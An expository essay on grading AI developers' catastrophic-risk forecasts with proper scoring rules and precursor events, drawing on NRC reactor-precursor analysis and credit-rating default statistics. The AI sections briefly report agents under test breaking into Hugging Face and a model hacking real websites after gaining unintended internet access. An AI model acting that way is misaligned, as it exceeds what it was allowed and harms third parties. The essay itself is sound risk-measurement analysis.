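# Scoring AI developers' catastrophic risk forecasts against precursor events

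## What scoring a risk forecast by precursor events involves

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which researchers call frontier systems. Several of them publish safety frameworks, which set out the very large harms the company worries about, how it tests its models for dangerous abilities, and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic's 2023 policy gives "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage" as its example of a catastrophe (quoted in Kasirzadeh, 2024, *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*). A regulator or an insurer might reasonably ask such a company how likely it thinks that outcome is, and whether its answer deserves any trust. Scoring by precursor events is one way to judge whether it does. The company gives probabilities for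 events that do occur, and that people think make a catastrophe more likely or show that one came closer, and someone grades those probabilities against what happened.

Scoring the catastrophe forecast itself does not work. Suppose one developer puts the chance of a catastrophe from its systems at 1% a year and another at 0.1%. Ten years without a catastrophe would have a 90% chance if the first figure is right and a 99% chance if the second is, so they would favour the smaller figure by a factor of only about 1.1. If a catastrophe did happen, hardly anyone would still care about the score. Lawsuits have the same problem. *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* notes that "no lawsuit can be brought after human extinction", and that courts may be unable to enforce a damages award after much smaller disasters too.

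### Proper scoring rules

A scorable forecast gives a probability p for an event that will either happen or not. The Brier score is the squared difference between p and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is therefore (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't, and it ranges from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, which is ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. It is never above 0, and higher is better.

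Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. Let q be the probability the forecaster believes and p the one it reports. By its own lights its expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which multiplies out to p² − 2pq + q, and that equals

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) does not contain p, so the forecaster's report does not affect it. The term (p − q)² is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. A forecaster that believes q therefore expects the lowest, and best, score by honestly reporting q, and reporting a different p adds (p − q)² to its expected score. A developer that believes 10% and reports 2% expects a score of 0.0964, compared with 0.09 if it reported 10%.

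Some scoring rules reward dishonest forecasts. Suppose a rule scores the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, with lower scores being better. A developer that believes an incident has probability q and forecasts p then has an expected score of q + p(1 − 2q), which is lowest at p = 0 whenever q is below one half. A developer that believed a serious incident had a 10% chance would do best to report 0%. For rare events such a rule is worse than useless, since everyone who understands it reports 0%.

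The logarithmic score passes the test as well. Its expected value is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and the slope, q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero exactly at p = q. The two rules differ in how heavily they penalize errors in small probabilities. Suppose a developer believes the probability is 1% but reports 0.01%. On average, this worsens its score by about 0.0001 under the Brier rule and about 0.036 under the logarithmic rule, some 370 times as much. If the event then happens, the Brier score is 0.9998 instead of the 0.980 an honest report would have received, a difference few people would notice, while the logarithmic score is −9.2 instead of −4.6. This matters for the choice of rule because the precursors closest to catastrophe are also rare. However, a forecaster who reports 0% for an event that happens gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity, so anyone using that rule needs to set a floor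 on the probabilities they accept.

A proper score is guaranteed to encourage honest forecasts only if the forecaster cares about nothing but the score and cannot influence the event. A developer may care much more about releasing a model on time than about a Brier score difference of 0.0064. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, similarly worry that limits on estimated risk may give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. A proper score penalizes such estimates, but whether the penalty outweighs the gain depends on what consequences a regulator or insurer attaches to the score.

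### Calibration, and telling likely events from unlikely ones

A good score reflects both calibration and discrimination, which is also called resolution. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about one in ten of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 10% happens. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. A forecaster can have either ability without the other.

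Suppose three developers each answer the same 100 questions, and 10 of the events occur. Developer A says 10% every time. It is perfectly calibrated and its Brier score is 0.09, but its forecasts give no information about which events to prepare for. Developer B says 40% on 20 of the questions, of which eight happen, and 2.5% on the other 80, of which two happen. B is also perfectly calibrated, but it has separated the likelier events from the less likely ones, and its score is 0.0675. Developer C separates them just as well but says 80% where B said 40%. Its score is 0.0995, worse than A's, even though C knows far more than A does. C's problem is easier to fix, because a reader who notices the pattern can halve C's high numbers but can't work out from A's answers which events are likelier.

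This also explains why a raw score means little without a comparison. If an event happens one time in a hundred, a forecaster who always says 1% will get a Brier score of about 0.0099. That is close to the perfect score of 0, but it takes no knowledge beyond the base rate (how often such events happen). A developer's forecasts show skill only if they score better than the base rate on the same questions.

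### Four families of precursor

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report safety information to governments, other developers and independent experts. This information includes evidence of dangerous capabilities, concrete harms and safety incidents, and near misses. Developers could forecast all three kinds of event, as well as attempts at misuse.

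*Threshold crossings.* A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, defined in a developer's framework, that triggers stronger safeguards. The precursor is a model reaching that level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a review of twelve frameworks led by researchers at SaferAI, cites one of OpenAI's thresholds for AI self-improvement. That threshold is a generational improvement in models achieved in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustained for several months.

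*Serious incidents* are events that a law or code obliges a developer to report to an authority. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. This is the obvious candidate from that year, though whether a law required a report depends on how that law defines its terms.

A *misuse attempt* is any attempt to use a model to do harm, whether or not it succeeds. Meta's framework, as quoted by Stelling and colleagues, describes a scenario in which an attacker automates a whole cyber operation against a well-protected company, for instance to hold it to ransom. A customer's attempt to do that with a Meta model would count even if every step failed.

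*Near misses* are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. The blogger thezvi, writing in *Anthropic Risk Report* about a report that Anthropic published in August 2026, notes that in one of the company's evaluations its AI had open, unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, which resulted in three incidents of hacking real websites. The other occasions could all be counted as near misses, but a stricter count would exclude most of them because the AI never tried to do anything with the access.

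Public records cover these families of events unevenly. Kolt and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 2,000 reports, covered tangible harms from deployed systems and did not track near misses. So for near misses, and probably for most misuse attempts, outsiders depend on what the company chooses to look for and disclose.

### What makes a good precursor

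**The precursor event has to happen often enough.** A forecast of an event that happens once a decade is nearly as hard to score as a forecast of the catastrophe itself. How many events are enough is a statistical question. There is usually a trade-off, because frequent events are mostly mild (thousands of people try to talk a chatbot into something it should refuse) and alarming ones are mostly rare.

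**The forecast has to resolve by a clear rule.** To resolve a forecast is to settle, by a rule fixed beforehand, whether the event happened. Most capability thresholds don't provide a clear rule. Stelling and colleagues scored eight of the twelve frameworks at 10% or lower for quantitative risk thresholds, and gave "meaningful uplift" as a typical phrase that companies leave undefined. (Uplift is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with other tools.) OpenAI's self-improvement threshold is clearer because it includes a ratio and a reference year, but people could still disagree about what counts as equivalent progress. Developers can also change their thresholds. According to thezvi, Anthropic reworded its threshold definitions for the August report, and the new wording for biological weapons considers only whether a model can substitute for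 scarce human expertise. Thezvi also expects that if a laboratory's model technically crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the laboratory would modify the threshold or otherwise ignore the event. Because a forecast could resolve differently under new wording, a scoring scheme would need to use the wording from the day of the forecast.

The forecaster must not control the decision about whether a precursor event has occurred, because a company that decides for itself whether its model has crossed a threshold can make its own forecast come true.

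**The precursor must have a known link to catastrophe.** The link is how much more likely catastrophe is if the precursor has occurred than if it has not.

Kasirzadeh treats Anthropic's policy as a measurement model, which social scientists use to connect something they cannot observe with things they can. Here, catastrophic risk is the unobservable quantity and test results are the indicators. She asks whether the indicators track the risk, and doubts it because several models that each fall below a threshold might exceed it in combination, and because AI could contribute to a catastrophe indirectly, for example by setting off an arms race. In either case, a catastrophe could occur without any single model crossing a threshold.

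The legal scholar Gabriel Weil faces the same difficulty with punitive damages, which he proposes as a way to make companies pay for risks that no court could compensate. He concedes that penalties for small incidents deter only large incidents that are associated with more likely small ones. If the worst scenarios produce few near misses, the penalties would do little to deter them, and a score based on precursors would be of little use for judging forecasts of them. Thresholds have a further complication because crossing one triggers stronger safeguards. If the company handles the crossing well, the chance of catastrophe might barely change.

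### From the precursor to the catastrophe

Write C for a catastrophe in a given year and Z for the precursor. Then

P(C) = P(C|Z) P(Z) + P(C|not Z) P(not Z)

where P(C|Z) is the probability of catastrophe if the precursor occurs and P(C|not Z) the probability if it does not. This is ordinary probability theory and holds for any two events. Scoring forecasts of Z tests P(Z) and nothing else on the right-hand side.

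Suppose two developers both put P(Z) at 20% and P(C|not Z) at 0.1%. If one puts P(C|Z) at 1% and the other at 10%, their total probabilities of catastrophe are 0.28% and 2.08%. Their forecasts of Z will always receive identical scores, even though these totals differ by a factor of more than seven.

By the same formula, an error in P(Z) changes the estimate of P(C) by that error times P(C|Z) − P(C|not Z). For the developer with the 1% figure, an error of ten percentage points in P(Z) changes the estimate by 0.09 percentage points. If the two conditional probabilities are equal, the error doesn't affect the estimate, and Z is not a precursor of C.

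P(Z) is an upper limit on P(C) if the catastrophe cannot happen without Z, because P(C|not Z) is then zero. So when a developer with a good record on such forecasts says an ability is unlikely to appear this year, its forecast also puts a credible upper limit on the probability of any catastrophe this year that requires the ability. This holds only if Z is truly necessary, and Kasirzadeh's combined models are a counterexample for thresholds applied to one model at a time.

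Conditional probabilities such as P(C|Z) have to be calculated from a model of how one event leads to the other, or elicited from experts, because the catastrophe C has not been observed and so its frequency after Z cannot be counted. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that there is no consensus on the state of the art for such models in AI. The methods that engineers use elsewhere assume that people can specify in advance the ways a system might fail, and general-purpose AI systems in open-ended settings fit that assumption poorly.

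### Whether developers publish numbers today

No developer appears to have published a numeric probability of catastrophe from its own systems as of early October 2026. A December 2025 review by Stelling and colleagues found no framework that gave probability or severity scores for its risk models, or that expressed the company's risk tolerance as the product of the two. Some had partial measures. xAI defined severity as more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, Cohere rated the likelihood of various harms in words from low to very high, and NVIDIA had a scoring formula but did not seem to apply it to any particular scenario.

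Other industries set numerical limits on risk. Koessler and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. They say AI companies have not done the same because risk estimates for AI are still "highly unreliable", and they advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now.

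The review by Stelling and colleagues covered frameworks, which are policies. Since then the more informative documents have been risk reports, in which a developer assesses particular models. Anthropic's reports describe risk in words rather than numbers. A pilot report by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) put the risk that misaligned models (models acting against their developers' intentions) would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". In February 2026 Anthropic published its first Risk Report under its revised policy and said it expected to publish one every three to six months. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the part on automated research and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but judged the report's own evidence inadequate to establish this. It based its agreement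 on later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. In effect, METR used the non-occurrence of a precursor as evidence about the catastrophe, without putting a number on either.

The August 2026 report came closer to a calculation. According to thezvi, Anthropic broke the risk from misalignment into parts and factored each part into the probability that the misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that nobody prevents. This is the basic structure of a decomposed risk model, which estimates the risk of catastrophe by combining smaller quantities, but the entries are phrases such as "low", "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely" rather than numbers. Thezvi accepts the breakdown as an accounting identity but doubts that anyone can measure the pieces.

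*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised its overall estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents. So Anthropic already treats some incidents as evidence about catastrophe. If it gave numbers, outsiders could check the size of the change. The developer in the example above, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% if Z happens, should go from 0.28% to 1% on learning that Z has happened. A move from "very low" to "low" could be a doubling or a hundredfold increase, so nobody can score it.

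## Nuclear power: precursors with a calculated link to core damage

Engineers can calculate P(C|Z) for a nuclear reactor. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has done so since 1979 for real events, such as a backup generator failing to start. Its Accident Sequence Precursor programme estimates the probability that each event would have ended in core damage, meaning that the fuel overheats and starts to melt. Core damage alone falls short of catastrophe, because a containment building surrounds the reactor. When about half the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the building kept in most of the radioactive material.

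### Why the programme began

In 1975 the NRC published the Reactor Safety Study, which calculated the probability of core damage with event trees and fault trees because core damage was too rare to estimate its probability from past cases. An event tree starts with a problem, called an initiating event, such as the loss of power from the grid. It then branches at each safety system according to whether that system works, and each path ends in either a safe shutdown or core damage. Analysts calculate the probability at a branch with a fault tree, which traces the system's failure back to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it.

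In a hypothetical example, a plant loses grid power once in 20 years, its backup generators are unavailable 1% of the time, and core damage follows whenever the two coincide. Core damage by this path has a frequency of 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 a year, or once in 2,000 years.

The Lewis Committee reviewed the study in 1978. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), the committee advised the agency to make more use of operating data and to analyse potentially serious precursors with the study's methods as they occurred. The Three Mile Island accident happened in March 1979, and the programme began that summer, according to Sattison's *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (2004).

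An event in September 1977 shows why the committee's advice was sound. A pressure-relief valve at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio opened nine times and then stuck open. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the cooling water. The NRC now estimates that the 1977 event had about a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to core damage, but it made that calculation only after the Three Mile Island accident.

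### How an event becomes a precursor

By law, plant operators must report any failure of a safety function and any departure from the terms of the plant's NRC license. NRC inspectors work on site at every plant, so they would readily notice a missing report, and Sattison calls compliance "virtually absolute".

Staff at Idaho National Laboratory read these reports, 100 to 200 in a recent year. They keep a report if the reactor shut down with complications, if the plant lost grid power or a cooling system, if a safety system could not do its job, or if their experience suggests the event could have led to core damage. This step removes about 85% of reports. An NRC analyst reviews the rest and can often rule one out with a simple calculation that uses pessimistic assumptions.

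For each remaining event, the analyst adjusts the NRC's risk model of that plant to match what happened. The analyst marks as failed whatever failed, leaves the other equipment at its usual probability of failing, and recalculates the probability of core damage. Even a pump that worked during the event keeps its usual probability of failing, because the aim is to find out what could have gone wrong next. The analyst also estimates the chance that the crew would have repaired the fault or worked around it in time.

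The calculation has two versions. If an initiating event occurred, the result is the conditional core damage probability (CCDP), the chance of core damage given that event. If equipment was broken but no initiating event occurred, the result is the increase in core damage probability (ΔCDP) over the whole time the equipment was out. In the invented plant, a loss of grid power has a CCDP of 1%, the chance that the generators are out. If the staff discover that the generators have not worked for three months, the ΔCDP is about 1.2%, which is the chance of losing the grid in those months (0.05 × 0.25) minus the small risk of core damage the plant would have had anyway.

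A second analyst checks the work, and the plant's operator then has 30 days to comment. The NRC counts other equipment that could have prevented core damage, but only if it was already in place, with written procedures and trained staff.

An event is a precursor if its CCDP or ΔCDP is at least 10⁻⁶, or one in a million. The NRC calls a precursor important at 10⁻⁴ and significant at 10⁻³, and it reports significant ones to Congress. Initiating events must also be at least as dangerous as a permanent loss of the plant's normal means of removing heat, so their threshold is sometimes higher and differs from plant to plant. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives a transformer fire at the Waterford plant a CCDP of 6×10⁻⁶, below that plant's threshold of 1.8×10⁻⁵, so the fire did not count. A loss of grid power at South Texas did count, although its CCDP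 was lower, at 4×10⁻⁶. Anyone forecasting the number of precursors would need to know these thresholds.

### Davis-Besse, 2002

Davis-Besse shut down to refuel on 16 February 2002. During the outage its operator, FirstEnergy, inspected the nozzles through which the control rods enter the lid of the reactor vessel, as it had committed to do after an NRC bulletin about cracked nozzles. Nuclear Engineering International's *Cracked nozzles lead to corrosion* reports that the company found cracks in three of them and told the NRC on 27 February. Investigating further, its staff cleared away deposits of boric acid, which the cooling water contains, and in early March they found a large cavity where the acid had eaten through the lid's carbon steel.

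Only a stainless steel lining about 9.5 mm thick remained at that spot, and it was there to resist corrosion, not to hold pressure. According to the NRC, if the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost coolant and the emergency systems would have started.

The analysts then asked how well those systems would have worked. In such an accident, pumps have to recirculate the spilled water from a sump at the bottom of the building. Debris and unsuitable paint could have clogged the sump, and a design fault might have stopped the high-pressure pumps during recirculation. Reyes (2005) told the commissioners in *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* that, together, these faults made the event a significant precursor, with a ΔCDP of 6×10⁻³, or about one in 170.

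In an invented example, if the lining had a 3% chance of bursting, and a burst would have led to core damage one time in five because of the sump or the pumps, the probability of core damage would be 0.6%. Analysts can get a pump's failure rate from test records, but they have to estimate the chance that a corroded lid gives way from engineering analysis and judgement, because nobody had a sample of corroded lids to count. Reyes says that in 2004 the NRC began writing a procedure for eliciting such estimates from experts.

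The NRC issued its final analysis in March 2005, so a forecast about significant precursors in 2002 would have taken three years to resolve. The NRC had kept the plant shut until March 2004, according to Power Magazine, so it had been running again for a year by then. The cavity had grown while the reactor was operating, and the NRC would have ordered a shutdown had it known, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* page. A count of precursors therefore depends on how hard people look for them as well as how often things go wrong.

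The NRC (1999) had a goal of no more than one significant precursor a year, and by 2005 its target was zero. The agency's own staff decide which events are significant, so they help judge whether their employer meets its target. In 1998, however, the commissioners insisted that this work stay independent of licensing.

### Counting precursors and adding up their probabilities

In 2024 the NRC received 165 event reports, analysed 24 of them and identified nine precursors, and it found a tenth through an inspection. It counted four precursors in 2018, three in 2019 and six in 2020. The total for 2015 to 2024 was 74, the lowest ten-year total since the programme began. With some 95 reactors running, that is about one precursor for every 13 reactor-years. The NRC classed two of the 74 as "important". The last precursor in its more serious category, "significant", was Davis-Besse in 2002.

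Adding up the precursors' conditional probabilities gives an expected number of core-damage accidents, and dividing that by reactor-years gives a frequency to compare with the risk models' predictions. For 1969–1979, analysts reviewed about 19,400 reports, found 169 precursors and estimated 2.3×10⁻³ core-damage accidents per reactor-year. The Reactor Safety Study had estimated about 5×10⁻⁵, more than 40 times lower. For 1980–1981 the precursor estimate fell to 1.6×10⁻⁴, which Sattison attributes to more reliable systems, added protection and less coupling between failures.

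That fall is less certain than it looks. In March 1978, a faulty power supply to the instruments at Rancho Seco, in California, led to the loss of normal cooling, and the NRC puts the chance of core damage at 0.3. About 70 reactors were running in 1980 and 1981, for a total of about 140 reactor-years. One more event like Rancho Seco in those two years would have added 0.3/140, or about 2×10⁻³ per reactor-year, and returned the estimate to its earlier level.

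The NRC's list of 57 significant precursors offers a rough check on the calculated probabilities of core damage. The probabilities for the 41 precursors from 1969 to 1979 add up to about 1.0, and one core-damage accident happened in those years (Three Mile Island, which the list leaves out because the damage was real). The probabilities for the 16 since then add up to about 0.06, and no core-damage accident happened. This match is encouraging but weak evidence that the probabilities are about right. A single accident would not be very surprising if the expected number had been anywhere from 0.1 to 4, and the analysts made their estimates knowing that the accident had occurred. Two events, Rancho Seco and a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama, account for 0.7 of the 1.0.

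Vicki Bier and other risk analysts have studied the statistics of such sums. The simplest objection is that they double count risk. Over 1,000 reactor-years at plants like the invented one, the grid fails about 50 times, and each failure has a CCDP of 1%, which adds 0.5 to the total. The generators are out for about ten reactor-years, during which the grid fails at a rate of 0.05 a year, which adds another 0.5. The sum is 1.0, twice the true expected number of accidents (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.5), because the method counts the same risk through both the grid failures and the generator failures. If an accident needs three independent failures, the sum can count it three times.

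Other errors push the sum down. Most of the NRC's plant models do not include fires or floods that start inside the plant, though the Browns Ferry fire has the highest probability on its list, at 0.4. Not all of the models included earthquakes until December 2017. Analysts make a rougher assessment of hazards that a model leaves out, but the sum still omits any hazard that nobody has thought of.

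The total is also noisy because a few events dominate it. Of the 74 precursors in 2015–2024, the two classed as important account for about 65% of the summed risk. Changes in method also affect the count. Reyes reported a significant rise in the mildest class of precursor between 1993 and 2004, and attributed 20 of the additional events to improved models and a wider scope of analysis. Sattison concluded that the programme's reports should not be used to infer overall risk trends.

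Reyes also reported that the NRC's plant models gave core damage frequencies within 15 to 20% of those from the operators' own models. The two sets of models would still agree if both left out the same failure path.

### Scoring a forecast through a precursor

An observer can use a precursor to score a probability forecast about a dangerous state that nobody can observe directly, if they know how likely the precursor is with and without that state. The NRC calculates the reverse, the probability of core damage given the precursor.

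Take a plant whose generators may or may not be badly worn. Worn generators fail 5% of their monthly tests, sound ones fail 1%, and the precursor is at least one failed test in a year. Let a be the probability of the precursor if the generators are worn, and b its probability if they are sound. Then

a = 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46

b = 1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 0.11

If the operator puts the probability of worn generators at p, it has implicitly forecast the precursor as well, with probability

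ap + b(1 − p) = b + (a − b)p.

A forecast of a 20% chance that the generators are worn implies an 18% chance of a failed test during a year of testing. At the end of the year, evaluators will know whether a test failed and can apply the Brier score to the 18% forecast.

The operator still gets its best expected score by reporting what it believes. If it believes q and reports p, its implied forecast of the precursor is off by (a − b)(p − q), so its expected score worsens by (a − b)²(p − q)². This penalty is zero only when p = q, unless a = b, in which case the precursor carries no information. Here (a − b)² is about 0.12, so a false report is penalized about an eighth as much as it would be if someone could inspect the generators and score the forecast directly. If a were 0.12 and b were 0.11, the factor would be 0.0001, and a scorer would need far more events to tell a good forecaster from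 a bad one.

Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, worked out when this kind of scoring is proper in general. They score a forecast against a proxy, a number available now that is statistically related to the true probability θ. Their main condition is that the scoring rule must reward a forecaster for reporting some feature of the proxy's distribution, such as its mean or median, and that feature must equal θ whatever θ is. For the quadratic rule, which is the Brier score reversed so that higher is better, the feature is the mean. They prove that this rule is strictly proper, meaning that only the honest report gets the best expected score, if and only if the proxy is unbiased, so that its mean is θ for every θ.

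The expected squared distance between a report p and the proxy is the squared distance from p to the proxy's average, plus the proxy's variance. The forecaster can't affect the variance, so the best report is the proxy's average. Individual values of the proxy don't have to be close to θ. Ordinary scoring is the special case in which the proxy is the outcome itself, which is 1 with probability θ and 0 otherwise.

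A raw precursor fails this test. If Z is 1 when the precursor occurs and 0 otherwise, its average is b + (a − b)θ, so an operator scored against Z and certain that its generators were sound would do best to report 11% instead of 0%. The rescaled quantity (Z − b)/(a − b) is unbiased. In the generator example, it equals about 2.5 after a failed test and −0.3 otherwise. Witkowski and colleagues define proxies as lying between 0 and 1, but the argument for the quadratic rule does not need that restriction. Scoring p against the rescaled quantity gives the same result as scoring the implied precursor forecast, b + (a − b)p, against Z and dividing by (a − b)².

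The proof also assumes that the forecaster knows how the proxy is distributed for a given θ. In the example, the operator and the scorer must agree on a and b, and even a small disagreement can badly distort the report when the dangerous state is unlikely. Suppose the scorer uses 0.11 for b and the operator thinks it is 0.16. The operator believes there is a 2% chance that its generators are worn, so it expects a failed test with probability 0.16 + 0.30 × 0.02, or about 0.17. To make its implied forecast match, it should report 16%, which is eight times the probability it believes. If the scorer's b were instead five percentage points higher than the operator's, the operator would do best to report 0%.

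Witkowski and colleagues tested their rule on forecasts of world events from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament. Their proxy was the average forecast of all participants on each question, pushed towards 0 or 1 by a formula tuned on earlier seasons. With four questions or fewer, proxy scores identified the better of two forecasters slightly more often than scores based on real outcomes did, probably because proxy scores are less noisy. They estimated that with 30 questions, proxy scores identified the better forecaster 73% of the time and outcome scores 82%, which suggests that the proxy was somewhat biased.

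This supports the mathematics, but the test was easier than one on catastrophes would be, because the questions eventually resolved and the researchers could use the outcomes to tune their proxy and measure its failings. An average of forecasters' opinions also differs from a precursor. If most forecasters share a mistake about a catastrophe, a forecaster who shares it will score well against that average.

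### What is missing for AI

The NRC's first models needed four initiating events and a set of event trees for each of the two reactor designs in American commercial use. Nearly every path that mattered ended in core damage. Nobody has a comparable list for general-purpose AI. Jackson and colleagues add that AI systems can fail in ways that hide the error, and that the reasoning behind their outputs is opaque. They describe one adaptation of nuclear-style risk assessment to AI, but it gives broad bands of risk because there is no record of failures from which to derive probabilities. Researchers have had more success with narrow scenarios that they can break into steps, such as a single type of cyberattack.

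Reactors also change slowly. A plant runs for decades, and the same kinds of pump and generator fail at dozens of sites, so a failure rate measured in one year is a fair guide to the next. AI developers, by contrast, replace their leading models within months. A new model may have new abilities and fail in new ways, so last year's incident count is a much weaker guide to this year's.

Nobody has estimated a, the chance of an incident if the dangerous state holds, or b, the chance if it doesn't, and this is the largest gap. Suppose a developer forecasts a 30% chance of a serious incident this year, and the dangerous state is that its models would cause a catastrophe if an opportunity arose. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.1, the forecast implies a 25% chance that the models are dangerous. If b is instead 0.29, because clumsy but not dangerous models also cause many incidents, it implies less than 2%.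 Nobody has records that would show which value of b is right.

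## Credit rating agencies: published default statistics as a track record

Credit rating agencies have the kind of track record that AI lacks. An agency such as S&P, Moody's or Fitch gives a company or bond a letter grade for how likely the debt is to be repaid. S&P's scale runs from AAA through AA, A, BBB, BB, B and CCC to C, with D for borrowers in default. Investors call grades of BBB− and above investment grade, and the rest speculative grade. Highly rated companies rarely default, but S&P has rated enough companies for long enough to count the few defaults.

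### Counting defaults by cohort

On 1 January each year, S&P groups every company it rates into a cohort and tracks those companies whatever happens to their ratings afterwards. A company that stays rated for ten years therefore joins ten cohorts. The one-year default rate for a grade is the share of companies that began the year with that grade and defaulted before the year ended. Three-year and ten-year rates are calculated by tracking the same cohort for longer. S&P Global's *2024 Annual Global Corporate Default and Rating Transition Study* (2025) covers 23,831 companies since the end of 1980. Of the 6,815 that had a rating on 1 January 2024, 130 defaulted that year, or 1.9%. The average default rates for 1981 to 2024 are below, with the worst single year for each grade.

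| Grade | Defaulted within 1 year (%) | Within 3 years (%) | Within 10 years (%) | Worst one-year rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| AA | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| A | 0.05 | 0.19 | 1.03 | 0.38 |
| BBB | 0.14 | 0.67 | 2.86 | 0.99 |
| BB | 0.56 | 3.12 | 10.44 | 4.24 |
| B | 2.93 | 10.46 | 22.02 | 13.84 |
| CCC/C | 26.12 | 41.32 | 50.43 | 49.46 |

No company rated AAA at the start of a year has defaulted during that year. This record covers about 3,900 company-years, estimated from the study's rounded percentages. Over ten years, AAA companies have defaulted slightly more often than AA companies, but S&P cautions that small samples can produce reversals like this.

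Agencies also publish transition tables, which show how companies move between grades. On average, 87% of AAA companies are still AAA a year later and 9% have slipped to AA. A downgrade works as a precursor event, and anyone can count how often default follows. About 0.14% of companies rated BBB at the start of a year default during that year, compared with 26% of those rated CCC or below, a rate nearly 190 times as high. The median defaulter was rated B+ seven years before default, B− nine months before and CCC about a month before. The NRC has to use a model to estimate the equivalent probability for reactors.

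### Scoring an order of grades

The Brier score doesn't apply directly to credit ratings because a grade is not a probability. For example, S&P Global Ratings (2025) defines AAA as an "extremely strong" capacity to meet financial commitments. The default rate for a given grade also varies widely from year to year. Among B-rated companies, it was 13.84% in 1991 and 0.25% in 2007.

Agencies use the Gini ratio to measure how well their grades rank companies by default risk. It is based on a curve that starts with the worst-graded companies and plots the share of all defaulters found against the share of companies checked. Random grades would give a diagonal line, while perfect grades would put every defaulter at the bottom of the ranking, so the curve would reach 100% almost at once. The Gini ratio is the area between the actual curve and the diagonal, divided by the area between the perfect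 curve and the diagonal, so it is 0 for random grades and 1 for perfect ones.

Suppose S&P had only two grades, speculative and investment. Speculative-grade companies make up 41.2% of the total and account for 96.9% of defaults within a year, and about 1.5% of all companies default. With two grades the ratio of areas simplifies to

(0.969 − 0.412) / (1 − 0.015) ≈ 0.57.

S&P's full set of grades scores 0.83 over one year, 0.75 over three and 0.69 over seven, so the finer grades add a lot of information.

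The Gini ratio measures discrimination, not calibration. If twice as many companies defaulted in every grade, each grade's share of the defaults would be the same and the ratio would not fall. A reader can test calibration by treating each grade's long-run average default rate as a forecast. The forecast for B would be 2.9% every year, which was not far from the actual rate in 2024 (1.7%) but far below the rate in 2009 (10.9%). S&P promises only that its grades are in the right order of risk, so it can't fairly be faulted for the 2009 miss.

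In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress required the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study whether each rating grade should correspond to a range of default probabilities under standard conditions of economic stress. In 2012, SEC staff recommended that the commission take no further action on the idea and concentrate on disclosure.

### The disclosure duty in the United States

The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006 let agencies register with the SEC as "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations", or NRSROs. Exhibit 1 of the application, *Form NRSRO*, contains their performance statistics. The Act required figures for the short, middle and long term but let agencies choose how to present them, which made comparison difficult. Dodd-Frank ordered the SEC to make the figures comparable, and the SEC adopted amendments in 2014. According to the SEC's *Rule 17g-1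 and Form NRSO Supporting Statement (Final)*, the amended instructions standardise the default and transition statistics for one, three and ten years, and include a sample matrix for agencies to follow.

Each row of the matrix is a starting grade, and the columns give the share of ratings that ended in each grade, in default, paid off, or withdrawn for other reasons. *Credit ratings performance measurement statistics* (2025), a filing by the Japanese agency JCR, follows the ratings JCR had outstanding at the end of 2023 for one year and those outstanding at the end of 2021 for three years. The exhibit therefore shows one recent cohort for each period, while S&P's study averages 44 one-year cohorts.

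For a small agency, one cohort gives very little evidence of accuracy. In Egan-Jones' *Exhibit 1 Credit Ratings Performance Statistics* (2025), one table starts with one AAA rating, two at AA+ and four at AA. A change to one of the four AA ratings moves the published rate for that grade by 25 percentage points. JCR's table for financial institutions starts with seven AAA ratings and four at AA+. All eleven kept their grade, but that is too few ratings to tell whether JCR is accurate or lucky.

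### Who defines a default, and who drops out of the count

S&P's default count depends heavily on how it defines default. It counts a debt exchange as a default if a distressed borrower gives investors materially less than it originally promised. Such exchanges made up 59% of the 145 defaults in 2024, while missed payments made up 19% and bankruptcy filings 22%. Counting only missed payments and bankruptcies would have given 59 defaults. S&P also treats a company that emerges from default as a new company, so the cinema chain AMC appears three times in the 2024 list, in January, May and July.

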